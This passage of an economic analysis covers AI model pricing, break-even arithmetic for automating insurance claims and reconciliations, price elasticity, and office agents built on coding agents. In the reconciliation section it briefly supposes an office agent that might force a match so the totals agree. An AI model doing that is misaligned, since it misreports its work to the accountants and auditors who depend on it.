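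Oxford Economics' *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026) forecasts that American companies' spending on AI will rise from $230 billion to more than $1.75 trillion by 2030. That would exceed the current wages of all office staff and software developers combined. But the forecast includes cloud computing, consulting and software with AI built in, and much of this would presumably replace older technology spending rather than wages.

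### Weak points of the method

The formula uses today's wage bill as the upper limit, so it leaves out any extra software that firms order as coding gets cheaper. It therefore probably underestimates programming more than process automation, where Lorica expects less new demand.

It also treats tasks as if a firm could remove them one at a time. If a model saves each clerk eight hours a week, an accounts department with five clerks can do the same work with four, but a small firm with one bookkeeper still needs a bookkeeper. Large employers can also leave vacancies unfilled, as call centres can. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office employment to decline between 2025 and 2035, but with about 1.7 million openings a year, nearly a tenth of the jobs, to replace people who leave these occupations for good. Treating tasks separately can also understate savings. Once a model can do every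 step of a process, the firm no longer pays for handing cases back and forth, and savings may jump.

Finally, assuming that sellers receive a fixed share of the savings means assuming that competition doesn't lower their prices. Another Fortune (2026) article estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing prices down by 30 to 50 percent a year. If a model company receives $10 of a $40 saving and a rival forces it to halve its price, the company gets $5 and the buyer keeps $35. Process automation could then bring large returns to insurers and manufacturers while adding little to AI companies' revenue.

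## How do falling model costs change what is worth automating and how much is spent?

Models get cheaper every year, but this matters less for routine business processes than for agents that work on one case for a long time, or for checks that nobody would pay a person to make. Reading an invoice already costs about a cent in tokens, and a firm that automates invoice processing spends far more on integration, checking and handling exceptions.

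### How fast prices are falling

The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to research by Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

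The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. Models have been able to read an ordinary invoice for some years, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for that kind of work.

Comparisons between individual models also show large falls in cost. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Rijo, customers' cost per task is about 40 percent lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Cheaper tokens explain only part of that. The tokens for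 the one-hour coding session described earlier would cost 50 cents with Opus 5.5 instead of 62.5 cents, a fifth less, so the new model must also use about a quarter fewer tokens per task.

Studies of list prices find slower falls:

| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 92% (13-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token for a given capability, weighted by use on one marketplace | 71% |
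| Zhu | List price per token for a given capability | about 40% |
| Zhu | List price of the same model over time | about 7% |

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score estimated from many benchmarks to make a price index. The index's 40 percent fall is uncertain, because other reasonable ways of treating the benchmarks give falls of 29 to 59 percent. The whole fall came in 2025, much of it in a few months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

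*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major company. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, so its prices may differ from what a large company such as a bank pays.

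These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI always picks the cheapest model that reaches the score and counts the tokens it needs. Zhu and Zhang and colleagues measure the price per token across many models, including expensive ones. A firm handling claims would most like to know the price of a completed task. Zhu found no clear fall in that price, but had token counts from only one point in time and included very few of the cheapest models, so the result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

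### Why bills can still rise

As prices fall, buyers spend much of the savings on better models instead of cutting their bills. On OpenRouter, the price of a given capability fell by 71 percent a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly because buyers move to rivals' newer models. Anthropic's customers also favor new models, and those released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

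*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT's FutureTech group, reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. A firm that always wants the best model may therefore never see its costs fall.

Agents also use more tokens than they used to. According to Zhang and colleagues, coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. Even if the price per token had halved over those months, each request would have cost 44 percent more.

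About 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said that operating costs limited their use of AI, which suggests that most organisations have other reasons for not using models more.

A firm also has to change models to benefit from most price falls, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. A programmer may only have to choose a different name from a menu, but an insurer has to test the new model on old claims, adjust its instructions and perhaps get approval from its auditors. On OpenRouter, a leading model loses half its share of use in nine weeks in programming, 19 in finance and 22 in legal work. Developers stop offering a model after a median of 16 months, so an insurer eventually has to switch anyway, and retesting is a regular part of integration cost.

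### When a process is worth automating

A firm gains from automating a process if

N × (h − xh − m − rv − eL) > F

The terms in brackets begin with what a person costs per case and subtract everything the firm still pays after automating. An invented insurer that settles small claims could have these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Cases per year | 200,000 |
| h | Cost of a person handling one case | $6 |
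| x | Share of cases that become exceptions | 15% |
| m | Model cost per case | $0.20 |
| r | Share of cases that a person reviews | 20% |
| v | Cost of one review | $1.50 |
| e | Share of cases with an uncaught error | 0.5% |
| L | Loss from one uncaught error | $40 |
| F | Yearly integration cost | $500,000 |

The integration cost could be $900,000 spread over three years, plus $200,000 a year for upkeep. At Opus 5.5 prices, 20 cents pays for 30,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, enough to read a claim form and a long policy and reason a little about them.

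The insurer used to spend $6 on each claim. It now spends an average of 90 cents on exceptions, 30 cents on reviews, 20 cents on errors and 20 cents on the model. It saves $4.40 per claim, or $880,000 a year, and has $380,000 left after paying for integration.

Suppose the claims are harder, and an agent has to go through photographs, medical records and earlier letters. It might use 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, which cost $3. If everything else stays the same, the insurer loses money until the price falls:

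| Model cost per claim | Gain before integration | Gain after integration |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $320,000 | −$180,000 |
| $0.23 ($3.00 after a 13-fold cut) | $874,000 | $374,000 |
| $0.20 | $880,000 | $380,000 |
| $0.015 ($0.20 after a 13-fold cut) | $917,000 | $417,000 |

The same price cut is worth about $554,000 a year to the insurer with hard claims and $37,000 to the one with easy claims. If retesting a cheaper model costs $40,000 in staff time, the second insurer wouldn't recover the cost of switching within a year.

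The insurer with hard claims breaks even once the model costs $2.10 per claim. That would take less than two months at Epoch AI's rate of price decline and a little over eight months at Zhu's, so the disagreement about how fast prices fall changes the date by only several months. Breaking even would take much longer if prices stayed flat, as Zhu's index did in early 2026, or if the agent used more tokens as they got cheaper.

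For the easy claims, cheaper integration or fewer exceptions would be worth more than a cheaper model:

| Change | Extra gain per year |
|---|---|
| Integration cost falls from $500,000 to $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Exceptions fall from 15% to 10% | $60,000 |
| Model price falls 13-fold | $37,000 |
| Reviews fall from 20% to 10% of claims | $30,000 |
| Uncaught errors fall from 0.5% to 0.25% | $20,000 |

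Integration cost also determines which firms can profit from automation. With the values above, an insurer needs about 114,000 claims a year to break even. A free model would lower that only to about 109,000, so an insurer with 100,000 claims would still lose money. If integration cost $150,000 a year, perhaps because coding agents did much of the work, an insurer would need only about 34,000 claims.

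Total costs can also fall when the token bill rises, so a finance director who looks only at the token bill might cancel a project that saves money. Suppose the insurer replaces its single model call with an agent that costs 80 cents per claim, and the exception rate falls from 15 to 3 percent. The token bill rises by $120,000 a year, from $40,000 to $160,000, but the insurer spends $144,000 less on exceptions, a net saving of $24,000.

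The rule assumes that exceptions cost the same as other cases, but the cases left to people are usually the hardest. If each exception costs $12 instead of $6, the insurer's gain falls by $180,000. On the other hand, the rule counts the cost of the model's errors but not the clerks'. If clerks let just as many errors through, automating adds no error costs, and the insurer's gain is $40,000 higher. The rule also assumes that the insurer can turn saved staff time into money.

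### What happens to total spending

Whether AI companies earn more or less after a price cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, use changes in proportion to price^(−ε). Revenue is price times use, so

revenue changes in proportion to price^(1−ε)

A 13-fold fall in price then gives:

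| Price elasticity | Use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 times as much | 17% of the old level |
| 1.0 | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 28 times as much | 2.2 times the old level |

But elasticity probably varies with price. The insurer with hard claims buys nothing while the model costs more than $2.10 per claim. Just below that price, it automates all 200,000 claims and spends about $420,000 a year. If the price keeps falling to 20 cents, its spending drops to $40,000, because it has no more claims to process. The effect of a price cut on total spending therefore depends on how many firms are still waiting for a lower price and how many have already automated.

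Lorica expects this limit to affect office work more than programming, because companies may order more software when it gets cheaper, but cheaper processing doesn't give an insurer more claims to process. If so, programming could keep growing as prices fall, while AI companies' revenue from processing claims would peak and then decline.

The argument holds for work that firms already do, but cheap models also make new work worthwhile. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, points out that much useful work, such as checking every contract, needs only a good enough model applied many thousands of times.

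Such work can be worth doing even if each case is worth very little. Suppose a retailer pays 500,000 supplier invoices a year, and one in 100 leaves out an agreed discount worth $50. Checking an invoice is then worth 50 cents on average, so the retailer wouldn't pay a person $6 to do it. A model could check each invoice for 20 cents and pass 2 percent to a person, which adds 12 cents per invoice. If the model finds all the missing discounts, the retailer gains 18 cents per invoice, or $90,000 a year before integration costs. A 13-fold cut in the model's price would double that gain, while the same cut raised the gain on easy claims by only 4 percent.

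Such new work could replace some of the revenue AI companies lose as existing work gets cheaper, but it may add little value to the economy. The discounts the retailer recovers come out of its suppliers' income, and the suppliers may buy models of their own to dispute the results.

The number of claims may not be completely fixed either. An insurer that pays small claims within minutes could receive more of them, because the trouble of claiming for a cracked phone screen would no longer put customers off. Automation can also reduce the number of cases, as it did with customer calls at O2.

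Demand for software has limits too, because people still have to review the extra code and decide what to release. Companies may buy more tokens for programming for a while, but they are unlikely to continue if the extra code is worth little.

### Evidence on how use responds to price

The most direct estimate is from the September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index. Appel and colleagues compared how much different tasks cost on the API with how often customers used Claude for them. Customers used Claude much more often for computer and mathematical tasks than for sales tasks, even though the former cost over 50 percent more. But when the researchers compared tasks within the same broad occupational group and adjusted for how people work with Claude on them, customers used Claude 0.29 percent less for a task that cost 1 percent more. At that elasticity, a 13-fold price fall would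 reduce revenue to about 16 percent of its old level.

The estimate is too weak to support that prediction. Appel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and after their adjustments, cost explained only 2.5 percent of the remaining variation in use. They compared different tasks in a single month and did not observe what customers did when a price changed. They also measured each task's share of total use. If every task became cheaper by the same proportion, those shares could stay the same while total use grew enormously. The comparison included only tasks people already gave to Claude both in chat and through the API, so it largely leaves out work that had been too expensive to try.

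*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, also concludes that overall demand responds weakly to price. Users keep paying for expensive models when the work is important, since a few dollars is little compared with an hour of a programmer's time. But some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new tasks that total token use increased. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

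Using data from OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical model loses about 0.7 percent of its share of use when its price rises by 1 percent. Many of the customers it loses switch to another model, so the figure measures competition between models and is weak evidence about total demand. The estimate may also be too low, because expensive models can have advantages that benchmarks miss.

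Market growth can't settle the question either. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price paid per token fell by 17 percent a year. If the lower price had caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 19, which is implausible. Even with prices adjusted for capability, it would be nearly 3. Better models, new kinds of agent and OpenRouter's own popularity must explain much of the increase.

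Total spending has so far risen quickly despite falling prices, apparently mainly because models can do more. If models stopped improving while prices kept falling, the revenue from work that firms have already automated could shrink. This would be more likely in process automation than in programming, because a model that reads a claim form correctly doesn't need to get much better, whereas programmers keep finding harder work for new models.

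### Who keeps the gain

AI companies have kept part of the gain from cheaper computing. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, according to Lorica. By the quarter to June 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar, including the cost of training new models. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter and a smaller operating loss the next. Its prices therefore can't have been very far below its costs, so investors weren't paying for most of its customers' savings.

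Open-weight models limit how much AI companies can charge, because any hosting company can run one and no single seller controls the price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes open reasoning models as an implicit price ceiling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, once cost 83 times as much per token as ordinary models. Within two quarters they cost about half as much per token as ordinary models, largely because of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

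Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Lower prices may well help the companies keep their customers, but they also mean that buyers still get most of the gain on work that older models already do well.

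Switching to an open model has to save a firm enough money to justify the trouble. If the open model costs 5 cents per claim instead of 20, an insurer with 200,000 claims a year saves $30,000, which might not cover testing and security checks. An outsourcing firm with 50 million cases would save $7.5 million. Large buyers of simple, repetitive work are therefore the most likely to switch, or to use the threat of switching to negotiate a discount. Companies that sell the best coding models are less likely to lose business this way as long as no open model does the hardest work equally well.

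Sellers can keep more of the savings from falling model costs by charging for each resolved case. Intercom, for example, introduced its customer service agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved request. With a fee per case, the seller keeps the saving from a cheaper model until the contract ends or a rival offers a lower fee, whereas a buyer on metered pricing who switches to a cheaper model gets the whole saving.

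Suppose a software company charges the insurer $1.50 for each easy claim its agent settles without passing it to a person. The agent settles 170,000 of the 200,000 claims, so the insurer pays $255,000 a year for work that uses $40,000 of tokens. When the token price falls 13-fold, the software company keeps the $37,000 saved on tokens.

The insurer may still prefer this arrangement. If the software company has already connected its agent to common claims systems, the insurer's own integration cost might be only $50,000 a year. It would then gain $615,000 a year, compared with $380,000 if it built the system itself. An insurer would break even at about 15,000 claims a year instead of 114,000. For smaller firms, sharing the integration work with a seller's other customers could matter more than any fall in token prices.

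A fee per case also gives the seller a reason to settle claims that a person ought to see. The insurer saves $4.50 when the agent settles a claim but loses $40 if the agent gets it wrong, so it should want a person to handle any claim with more than about an 11 percent chance of error. The seller earns $1.50 when the agent settles a claim and nothing when the agent passes one to a person, so it benefits from settling every claim unless it has to pay for mistakes. Customer service has a similar problem, because a customer who gives up may look the same in the records as one who got an answer. The contract could count a request as resolved only if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within, say, a week.

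Competition between insurers can then pass the savings on to policyholders. An insurer with 200,000 easy claims that runs its own system saves $1.90 per claim after paying for integration, while one with a million saves $3.90. If competition lowers premiums by $3 per claim, the larger insurer is 90 cents per claim better off than before either automated, and the smaller one is $1.10 worse off. The smaller insurer would still lose more if it went back to handling claims by hand.

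## Are coding agents becoming the means of automating business processes?

Coding agents are to some extent becoming the means of automating business processes, so programming and process automation partly overlap as sources of return. A coding agent can write a program that then handles a process without a model. An office agent can do the work itself each time, often by writing and running code that the user never sees. In both cases, the firm uses programming to save hours of office work.

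### Two ways to reconcile the accounts

At the end of each month, the manufacturer in the earlier example checks that its ledger agrees with its bank statement. Suppose the statement has 2,000 lines. Most match a ledger entry exactly, but one customer has paid three invoices in a single transfer, and another payment is $15 short because a bank took a fee. The check takes a clerk 15 hours a month, which costs $375 at $25 an hour.

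An accountant can automate the job by describing it to a coding agent, which writes a program and tests it on months that the clerk has already reconciled. The program matches amounts, references and dates, and lists the lines it can't match. If it matches 1,900 lines, the clerk spends five hours on the other 100, at three minutes each. Writing the program might take 5 million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens, which cost $26 at Opus 5.5 prices, and running it uses no tokens.

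An office agent starts from scratch every month. It downloads the statement, exports the ledger, writes temporary code to compare them, and searches the company's email for explanations of the entries that don't match. That might cost $14 in tokens. Suppose it explains 70 of the 100 difficult lines well enough for the clerk to check each in a minute. The clerk still spends 90 minutes on the other 30, plus 50 minutes checking a sample of the easy matches, because the agent may have handled them differently from last month.

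The manufacturer can also run the program and give only the leftovers to the agent. All the figures are invented:

| | Program | Office agent | Program, then agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to build it | $26 | none | $26 |
| Tokens per month | none | $14 | $5 |
| Clerk's time per month | 5 hours | 3 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Monthly cost, including the clerk | $125 | $102 | $72 |

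The combination is cheapest to run, but somebody has to specify and test the program. If an accountant spends 15 hours on this at $50 an hour, the manufacturer needs more than two years to recover the cost from what it saves over using the agent alone. An outsourcing firm with 5,000 similar clients would spend $840,000 a year on the agent's tokens, so a program that suited most of the clients would pay for itself almost at once.

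The program is more predictable, since the same files always produce the same result. But it can repeat the same error every month, and it may stop working when the bank changes the layout of its statements. An agent can usually handle a new layout, but it might accept a $15 difference in March that it flagged in February, or force a match to make the totals agree.

An auditor can read the program and rerun it on the March files. To check the agent's work, the auditor needs a record of the files the agent opened and the code it ran, and a second run may give a different answer. The manufacturer can remove much of this difference by saving the agent's temporary code each month.

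OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports that the company's own finance department uses its ChatGPT Work agent for similar work. The agent reportedly cut month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours by finding data, moving it into spreadsheets, reconciling it and checking the results. OpenAI sells the agent, and closing the books faster doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

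### Office agents built on coding agents

Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, grew out of its coding agent, Claude Code. People with no programming background were using Claude Code to file taxes, book theatre tickets and monitor tomato plants (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, which it called "Claude Code for the rest of your work". At launch, only subscribers on plans costing $100 or $200 a month could use it (Fortune, 2026). Cowork reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks while "the underlying code is abstracted away", according to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Rijo.

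The prospectus also says that people adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage. That is encouraging for office work, but Anthropic was much larger when it released Cowork in January 2026 than when it released Claude Code in February 2025, so it had more customers to offer a new product to. NDTV reports that an Anthropic executive expects demand for Cowork to far exceed demand for Claude Code. That hadn't happened in revenue per user by the third quarter, when Enterprise users without Claude Code still spent less than $75 a month on average.

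In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat, and in October it extended the merger to large organisations. *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a conversation starts as a chat, and that when a task requires code or files, Claude continues in the cloud and returns a finished document or analysis. A user who asks for a reconciled spreadsheet may never know that Claude wrote a program to produce it. *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that Claude Code remains a separate product, at least for now.

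People use Cowork for very different work than they do Anthropic's API, where coding is far ahead of office tasks. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorts 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 by the work Claude did. "Business process and operations" made up 33.4 percent, content creation and copywriting 16.4 percent, software development 8.7 percent, and infrastructure work, which is also technical, 7 percent.

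The 33.4 percent figure overstates the amount of process automation. The category includes reconciling spreadsheets, but also tasks that may be one-off, such as writing onboarding checklists and combining scattered updates into a report. It also includes work without its own category, such as finance and human resources. Customer support made up only 0.8 percent of sessions, probably because firms run it through the API or buy it from specialists. Both figures are shares of sessions and don't measure revenue.

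OpenAI has followed almost the same path. In April it introduced agents that run on Codex and that a team can build once and share, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT Work, also built on Codex, followed in July. It can repeat a task on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new message, which brings it closer to running a business process than a chat assistant is.

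OpenAI's user figures no longer separate coding from office work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the 10 million weekly users OpenAI announced in July covered both Codex and ChatGPT Work, and weren't necessarily paying. By late September the combined figure was more than 35 million, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Since December, OpenAI has also pooled the ChatGPT and Codex usage allowances on its Plus, Pro and Business plans, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026) reported in advance. Subscribers to these plans can now use the same allowance for coding and office work.

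### Programming by people who aren't programmers

Some office staff write programs with coding agents. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that knowledge workers outside software development made up about 20 percent of Codex's 5 million weekly users in June. In a given week, 72 percent of these workers produced documents, images, spreadsheets or similar files, and 46 percent wrote code. In one example, an executive builds a tool that reconciles files and produces a weekly report. In another, Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor, uses Codex to write scripts that update assignments and calendars on a course website, and estimates that this saves four or five hours a week.

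Codex use among non-developers has grown quickly, but from a low base. According to OpenAI, the number of individual users who weren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Yet Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of people with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks. At companies outside OpenAI, Codex accounted for 26.8 percent of the average engineer's output tokens, but only 1.9 percent of the average legal employee's.

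Coding agents also change what firms buy. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 percent of respondents whose organisations use AI said they had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with a coding agent. Tinkoff and colleagues report large differences between industries:

| Industry | Share that built instead of buying |
|---|---|
| Technology | 41% |
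| Healthcare | 39% |
| Financial institutions | 36% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 27% |
| Insurance | 19% |
| Public and social sector | 17% |

Insurers process huge numbers of claims, so their low figure is a reason not to assume that coding agents will quickly take over back-office work. But only 40 respondents worked in insurance, so a few different answers would have changed the figure noticeably.

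A firm that skipped a $20-a-month feature also counts the same in the 32 percent as one that cancelled a million-dollar system. A decision not to buy software doesn't show that the replacement works. Lieven Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, warns that companies shouldn't build everything themselves.

When a firm successfully builds its own software, its return can be much larger than what the AI company earns. If the manufacturer had been about to pay $10,000 a year for reconciliation software, the $26 program would save it most of that money. The software seller would lose a sale, and Anthropic's revenue would hardly change.

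### How to count a payroll project

Suppose a haulage company's payroll staff spend 600 hours a month calculating drivers' wages from timesheets. An engineer and the payroll manager use Claude Code to write a program that applies the overtime rules. They spend $6,000 on tokens, and the program saves 400 hours a month, worth $120,000 a year at $25 an hour.

The $6,000 would count as coding revenue, and the sessions would count as computer tasks in Anthropic's usage data. The $120,000 saving would appear in the payroll budget, but a payroll manager surveyed about whether AI had cut the department's costs might say no, because the finished program doesn't contain a model.

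It would help to classify each project by its purpose as well as by the tool:

| Tool | To improve software | To handle a business process | To produce a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Fix an app the firm sells | Write the payroll program | Write a set of product descriptions |
| Office agent | Summarise bug reports | Reconcile accounts each month | Draft a proposal |
| API | Run a coding product | Read invoices overnight | Generate advertising copy |

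The rows help show which products earn money for AI companies, and the columns help show what buyers gain from each use. Johnston and colleagues partly capture the columns by sorting Codex requests by the outcome the user asks for, regardless of the tools the agent uses. But the haulage company asked for code, so its request would still count as programming. Only the company knows what the code is for, so researchers would have to survey companies to find out.

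If taken far enough, classifying by purpose would leave almost nothing under programming, because nearly all business software ultimately serves some process. A reasonable limit is the gain that the paying firm expects. A software company that uses Claude Code to improve a payroll product it sells hopes to sell more software, so its spending belongs under programming. The haulage company wants cheaper payroll, so its spending belongs under business processes.

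Using coding agents to automate business processes could change the ranking. According to Menlo Ventures, companies spent $4.0 billion on coding products in 2025 and about $1.4 billion on products for IT operations and customer service. If a third of the coding money went into programs for firms' own business processes, counting it as business process automation would make the two categories about equal. Nobody has published the actual share. A third seems high for 2025, when professional developers dominated the market, but it could become realistic if more office staff build their own tools.

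### What remains after the code is written

A program that costs $26 to write can cost much more to maintain. If an accounts department builds 40 small tools and each needs six hours of maintenance a year, the total is 240 hours, or six working weeks. A company that sells finished software spreads this work over all its customers. A coding agent can make many of the repairs, but somebody has to notice that a tool has gone wrong, and the person who built it may have left.

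Access to data is a bigger risk than bad code in some of these tools. The reconciliation program needs to read bank statements, but an accountant in a hurry might give it a login that can also make payments, and save the password in a file. Companies also need to stop the person who makes payments from quietly changing the program that checks them. OpenAI lets administrators restrict what ChatGPT Work can reach, and uses a model to review important actions before the agent takes them. These controls can prevent some mistakes but don't replace approval by a second person.

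Knowledge of the process, much of it unwritten, is often harder to obtain than code. For example, a sales director may have told a clerk to let one customer deduct 2 percent from its payments, even though the customer's contract does not allow it. A coding agent that has only the contract would write a program that flags all of these payments.

Coding agents can also reduce this problem, because the clerk can now build the tool without first explaining the job to a programmer. This seems to me the best reason to expect them to matter in the back office.

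The evidence so far suggests that access to an agent isn't enough to get staff to use it. OpenAI's legal team moved most of its AI work to Codex within a few months, during which the company ran training sessions and regular feedback rounds. Legal staff at other companies had access to the same Codex but hardly used it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on factors such as access to files, managers' expectations, skills and ways of reviewing the work, but their data can't show which matters most.

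### Programming as an input to AI research

Another case for putting programming first, unrelated to office work, is that AI companies use coding agents to build better models, and better models can raise the return from every use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI do more and more of the work of developing its successors. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

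The usual measures miss most of this return. When Anthropic's own researchers use Claude Code, Anthropic earns no revenue from that use and bears the computing cost. The benefit comes later and is counted in other categories. If coding agents bring a new model forward by six months, and insurers spend $1 billion a year on that model to handle claims, then programming has produced $500 million of revenue that any breakdown would assign to process automation. The payroll project has the opposite problem, because its back-office gain is credited to programming.

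How much coding agents speed up research depends on what else the research needs. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent running experiments and deciding what to try next. If agents make the coding five times as fast, the project takes 68 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 60. Agents that also choose and run experiments could cut those 60 days, but experiments need computers, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would have little reason to commit so much if it expected code alone to decide the AI race.

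AI companies may also earn less from faster research than they spend to keep up with each other. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all speed up by the same amount, none gains an advantage, and much of the benefit goes to buyers because the companies compete for them. An insurer would then get a better model for processing claims even if it had never paid for a coding agent.
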